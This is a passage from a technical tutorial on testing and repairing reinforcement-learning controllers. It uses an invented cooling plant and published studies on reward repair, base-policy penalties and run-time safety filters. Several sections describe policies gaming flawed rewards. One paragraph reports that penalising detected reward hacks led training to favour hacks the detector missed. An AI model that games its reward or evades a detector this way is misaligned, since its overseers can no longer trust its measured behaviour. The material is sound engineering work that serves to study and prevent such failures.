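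Lee and colleagues cite earlier uses of importance sampling to find rare failures, and note that it does not account for the order of events leading up to a failure. Engineers can use a stress test to choose which disturbances need more runs, and then use importance sampling to estimate how often those disturbances cause failures.

### From hardware to limited release

Trials on real equipment must first confirm that what happens in simulation also happens outside it. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a real self-driving vehicle at reduced speed on a closed road, staging two scenarios from its automated search 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, and in 9 of 15 it failed to avoid a scooter while turning left.

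With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 45 to 92% for the pedestrian and 32 to 84% for the scooter. The trials still show that these failures were not artefacts of the simulator, but they do not measure how often such situations arise in traffic.

The next stage, often called shadow mode, is to run the policy alongside the old controller. The policy receives live measurements and calculates its actions, but only the old controller's commands reach the equipment. After a month, the cooling plant's engineer has 2,880 of the policy's decisions to compare with the old controller's. Shadow mode can expose a sensor that reports in the wrong unit, a message that arrives late, or weather that training never covered.

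Shadow mode can't show the consequences of the policy's actions, because only the old controller's commands are carried out. If the policy would cool the concrete at 3:00 and the old controller does not, the concrete is still warm at 9:00. The policy's commands for the rest of the day are then responses to a condition that its own earlier command would have prevented.

In a limited release, the policy controls a small part of the operation. The release might start with one floor in a mild month, with a technician able to switch back at any time. Alternating the two controllers in randomly ordered blocks of several days makes the comparison fairer. Single days would be too short because one controller's effects on the concrete last into the next day.

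The engineer should write down the conditions for stopping the release before it begins, when there is no pressure yet to explain away a bad result. The release also has to include the rare use cases. Grid requests come less than once a month on average, so the engineer could ask the grid operator for a few rehearsals before trusting the policy with real requests.

### What safety standards ask

No driving standard provides a ready-made pass mark for these tests. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues considered the two main ones: ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and SOTIF, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. They concluded that neither defines safety in a way that an engineer could use in a reward. They found the same problem with the prevailing standard for comfort, which measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine. Later in 2024,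 ISO published a separate specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard for collision avoidance in September 2018, after seeing results from the large sets of simulated encounters. These included rates of near-collisions, unnecessary alarms and reversed instructions. The results of the stress tests went to the development team.

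The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A cooling policy that only saves electricity would not normally be a safety component, but one that is the only thing keeping a machine from injuring people would be.

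## Repairing the reward and limiting the harm of remaining errors

When a policy fails a test, either the reward scores the bad behaviour too highly or training never found the good behaviour. It helps to know which before changing anything, because more training on a wrong reward usually makes the policy worse, and editing a sound reward to fix a training problem can break the reward.

### Scoring the failed run against a corrected one

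The engineer changes the failed run just enough to make it acceptable, then scores both versions with the reward used in training. If the failed run scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the corrected run scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the policy has not learned to get the higher score.

The invented cooling plant failed two earlier tests because rooms without thermostats got hot and the plant missed many of the cuts the grid operator requested. In the table, each start costs €2 and each measured degree-hour costs €4. Electricity costs €0.20 per kWh on the ordinary day and €1 during the request.

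| Failure | Version | Electricity | Starts | Measured degree-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rooms without thermostats, one day | Failed | 480 kWh | 6 | 0.3 | −109 |
| Hot rooms without thermostats, one day | Corrected | 590 kWh | 6 | 0.3 | −131 |
| Missed grid request, two hours | Failed | 36 kWh | 0 | 0 | −36 |
| Missed grid request, two hours | Corrected | 28 kWh | 0 | 1.5 | −34 |

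The hot rooms result from an error in the reward, which is €22 higher when the policy leaves them hot. The missed request is a training problem, and the policy probably needs more training on requests. Published cases include both kinds of error. The reward was wrong for the car that stops on the ramp, while Chen and colleagues' fixed comfort penalty was high enough in theory and failed only in training.

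The corrected run must be physically possible. If an engineer only edits the log, lowering the room temperatures but leaving the electricity at 480 kWh, the corrected day uses no extra electricity and the faulty reward looks correct. Replaying the day in the simulator with different commands and the same weather is safer. If the outcome depends on chance, the comparison should use averages over many runs.

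### What to change

Suppose the failed run saves $S$ euros on everything except discomfort and causes $\Delta D$ more measured degree-hours than the corrected run. The corrected run scores higher only if the price of a degree-hour satisfies

$$w\,\Delta D > S$$

For the hot rooms, $S$ is €22 and $\Delta D$ is zero. No price is high enough, so the engineer has to measure the other rooms. Those rooms add 9.0 degree-hours to the failed day and 0.7 to the corrected one, which changes the scores to −145 and −134 and puts the two days in the right order.

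| Result of the comparison | What to change |
|---|---|
| The failed run causes no more measured harm than the corrected one | The measurement |
| A price that the people affected would accept reverses the order | The weight |
| No saving could justify the harm | Replace the penalty with a limit, in training or at run time |
| The failed run depends on something the real equipment cannot do | The simulator |
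| The corrected run scores higher without discounting and lower with it | The discount factor |
| The corrected run scores higher either way | The training method, the observations or the amount of practice |

Both runs then join the automated tests of the reward, and the retrained policy has to repeat every test, including those it passed before.

Adding a separate penalty for each symptom often fails. If tenants complain that one corner office is hot and the engineer penalises heat there, the policy can save the same electricity by letting another room without a thermostat overheat.

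*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where a detector caught some reward hacks and missed others. Ordinary training led to a high rate of hacking. When the researchers penalised the hacks that the detector caught, training led to a high rate of hacks that it missed. The experiments used single-turn training, in which a policy gives one response per task, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a controller that acts for hours. The mechanism still applies to such a controller, because a penalty lowers the return of detected hacks but does not change the return of undetected ones. Once the penalty is in use, a low count from the detector also no longer means that hacking is rare.

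### Preference-Based Reward Repair

An engineer may know that the reward is wrong without being able to say which term to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose learning the correction from people's judgements of whole runs. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the engineer's formula and adds a neural network $g$ to it:

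$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero, and each round works like this:

1. Train a policy with the current reward.
2. Record some runs of that policy and an equal number from a reference policy, such as an old controller.
3. Ask a person which run is better, for every pair made of one run from each policy.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers collected so far.

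The fit assumes that a person chooses the run with the higher return more often the larger the difference is. That alone leaves too much freedom. If the person prefers the reference run and the proxy scores it lower, $g$ could raise the reference run or lower the other one. PBRR therefore minimises three terms together:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

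Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the corrections over run $\tau$. The first term measures disagreement with the person's answers. The second penalizes any correction where the original formula already ranked the pair correctly, which applies the two-run test above to every pair. The third penalizes changes to the better run when the formula was wrong, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse run. The weights on the second and third terms shrink as the data grow, so enough evidence can override these penalties.

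Suppose a proxy reward gives four plans 10, 8, 5 and 3 points, and the reference policy follows the third. A policy optimized for the proxy picks the first plan, which is terrible. A single comparison with the reference plan pushes the first plan's score below 5, so the next policy picks the second plan. If the second plan is the best, the repair is finished. If the fourth is the best, the repair stalls, because the second plan is better than the reference plan and the proxy already ranks it higher.

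Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks with known flaws, most of them from Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task, they treated health as the true objective and cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered | 361 | 722 |
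| Highway merge | Mean speed replaces travel time | 361 | 722 |
| Blood glucose | Cost replaces health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every other method on three of the tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch with the same number of comparisons. On the highway merge, learning from scratch did as well as PBRR. On the tomato task, learning from scratch was still unstable after about 1,800 comparisons. It had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it, so the policy stayed at one plant.

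These are large numbers of comparisons for a method meant to save human effort. A program, not a person, made them using the true reward, with some random errors. At a minute per comparison, two rounds of the epidemic task would take a person more than 200 hours. Much of this work is avoidable, since a round involves only 158 different runs, and someone who answers consistently could sort them with about 1,000 comparisons instead of 6,241. But PBRR performed worse on the tomato task when the answers were noisier, with the chance of judging a pair correctly falling, for example, from 90% to 75%. Real people comparing two simulated epidemics may well be less accurate than that.

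The reference policy can be poor, because PBRR needs it only for contrast. An untrained network worked about as well as the imitation-trained ones. The quality of the proxy reward matters more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward on the tomato task, PBRR did not recover good behaviour. In the glucose task, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse, so they advise using the same number of steps.

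### Holding the policy close to a base policy

The other approach leaves the reward wrong and limits how far training can exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues build it on their definition of a proxy, a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted. The correlation is

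$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ is the average over the base policy's steps and the two $\sigma$ are standard deviations over the same steps. The definition permits any error at all in situations that the base policy never reaches, and a policy that maximises the proxy tends to end up in exactly those situations.

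Their theorem limits the damage:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. The divergence $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit a given situation and take a given action there. It is the new policy's frequency divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus one.

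Suppose rooms in the plant are above 25 °C on 1% of steps under the old controller and on 10% under the new policy, with no other difference. Then

$$\chi^2 = 0.1 \times \frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.9 \times \frac{0.90}{0.99} - 1 \approx 0.82$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.82} \approx 0.54$. If the proxy improves by 0.7 standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least about 0.2. If the proxy improves by 0.4, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

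Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A second network learns to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's, and its output is used to estimate the ratio of a step's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever this ratio is high.

The guarantee has conditions that an engineer cannot fully check. The new policy must never do anything that the base policy has no chance of doing. The correct strength, $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, depends on a correlation with the true reward, which nobody has written down. People could rate a sample of logged steps to estimate this correlation. In some problems, no policy makes the right-hand side positive, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over the base policy.

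### Comparing states as well as actions

Language-model developers commonly use a simpler penalty, on the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. This penalty can fail to prevent harm in a machine that runs for hours, because small differences add up. If a policy cools a room slightly less than the old controller at every step, and the room warms by an extra 0.1 °C each quarter-hour, the room is 3.2 °C hotter after eight hours. Laidlaw and colleagues observed this effect in the glucose simulator, where a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They also proved that, in general, a penalty on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement.

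The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use $\chi^2$. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
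| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone gave very poor results in all four tasks. Adding a penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all four, but a penalty on actions alone failed to do so in two. In a fifth test, with a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the two penalties are equivalent, and using this penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94.

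The table reports best cases because, for each kind of penalty, it uses the strength that did best on the true reward, which an engineer could not look up. The form of the penalty also matters more than the table shows. On the highway merge, a penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, barely better than the base policy. A penalty using KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself, had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

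The penalty also limits how much the new policy can improve on a poor base policy. The penalised policy closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the merge and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. The cooling plant would have a similar problem. If the old controller never cools the concrete at night, it never reaches a state with cold concrete at dawn, and the penalty would discourage the night cooling that made reinforcement learning attractive. Lowering the penalty permits night cooling, but it also lets the policy exploit any loopholes in the reward. The engineer could first run the old controller with some night cooling, so that the base policy covers it. Otherwise the reward itself needs repair, which is what PBRR is meant for.

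### Limits at run time

The finished policy can still be wrong, so engineers usually put something simpler between it and the equipment.

Action bounds are the easiest protection to add. The plant's control unit could reject any chilled-water setpoint outside 6 to 12 °C and any compressor restart within 20 minutes of a stop. Bounds block absurd commands, but a long series of permitted commands can still overheat a room.

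A safety filter looks at consequences. At each step a model predicts the result of the policy's command $a_\pi$, and the filter sends the equipment the nearest command whose predicted result is safe:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}(a') \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$$

The difficult part is choosing the safe set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$, because it has to leave time to react. Suppose the server room must stay below 27 °C, warms by 0.4 °C per step without cooling, and keeps warming for two steps after a compressor starts. The model may be off by 0.3 °C. Leaving the compressor off for one more step is safe only if the room is now below

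$$27 - 0.4 - 0.8 - 0.3 = 25.5\ °\text{C}$$

A filter that waited for 26.9 °C would act correctly according to its own rule and still lose the servers.

Chen and colleagues' projection layer was a filter of this kind. Training may have credited the wrong command in their work, so an engineer who trains with a filter should record both the policy's command and the one the equipment received. A small penalty for each override also helps, because otherwise nothing in training discourages the policy from approaching the limit.

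A fallback controller takes over completely when a sensor fails, when the filter finds no safe command, or when overrides become frequent. It must handle whatever state the policy leaves the plant in, so its tests should start from those states rather than from normal operation. The plant should also stay on the fallback for about an hour before switching back, because frequent switching will wear out the compressors.

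One example from real hardware is the InnoCube satellite, whose safety module was set to switch the policy off if the satellite spun too fast. This rule is easy to trust because it needs only one measurement and no knowledge of the reward or the network. But a policy that slowly turned the satellite to face the wrong way would never have triggered it. On the EXL-50U tokamak, Xing and colleagues instead limited the policy to preset time windows.

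### Whether limits only move the problem

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. They were writing about limits during training, but the objection also applies to a filter, because somebody has to choose the 27 °C limit, decide where to put the sensor and define what counts as safe. Their own method has some of the same difficulty, since somebody has to choose the base policy and the strength of the penalty.

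The objection is right about harms that nobody has thought of. A limit on the server room, for example, does not help tenants in offices without thermostats. The objection is weaker for known dangers, because a limit is easier to specify than a reward. A reward must rank every pair of outcomes that training might reach, and a small error in that ranking can change the policy's whole behaviour. A limit only has to separate acceptable outcomes from dangerous ones, and the engineer can set it cautiously and accept a somewhat higher electricity bill. The number often comes from an equipment manual rather than a guess about preferences.

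This advantage disappears if the limit relies on the same faulty measurement as the reward. A filter that reads the thermostat in the one corner the policy keeps cool will not detect overheating in the rest of the server room, so the limit needs a sensor that the reward does not use.
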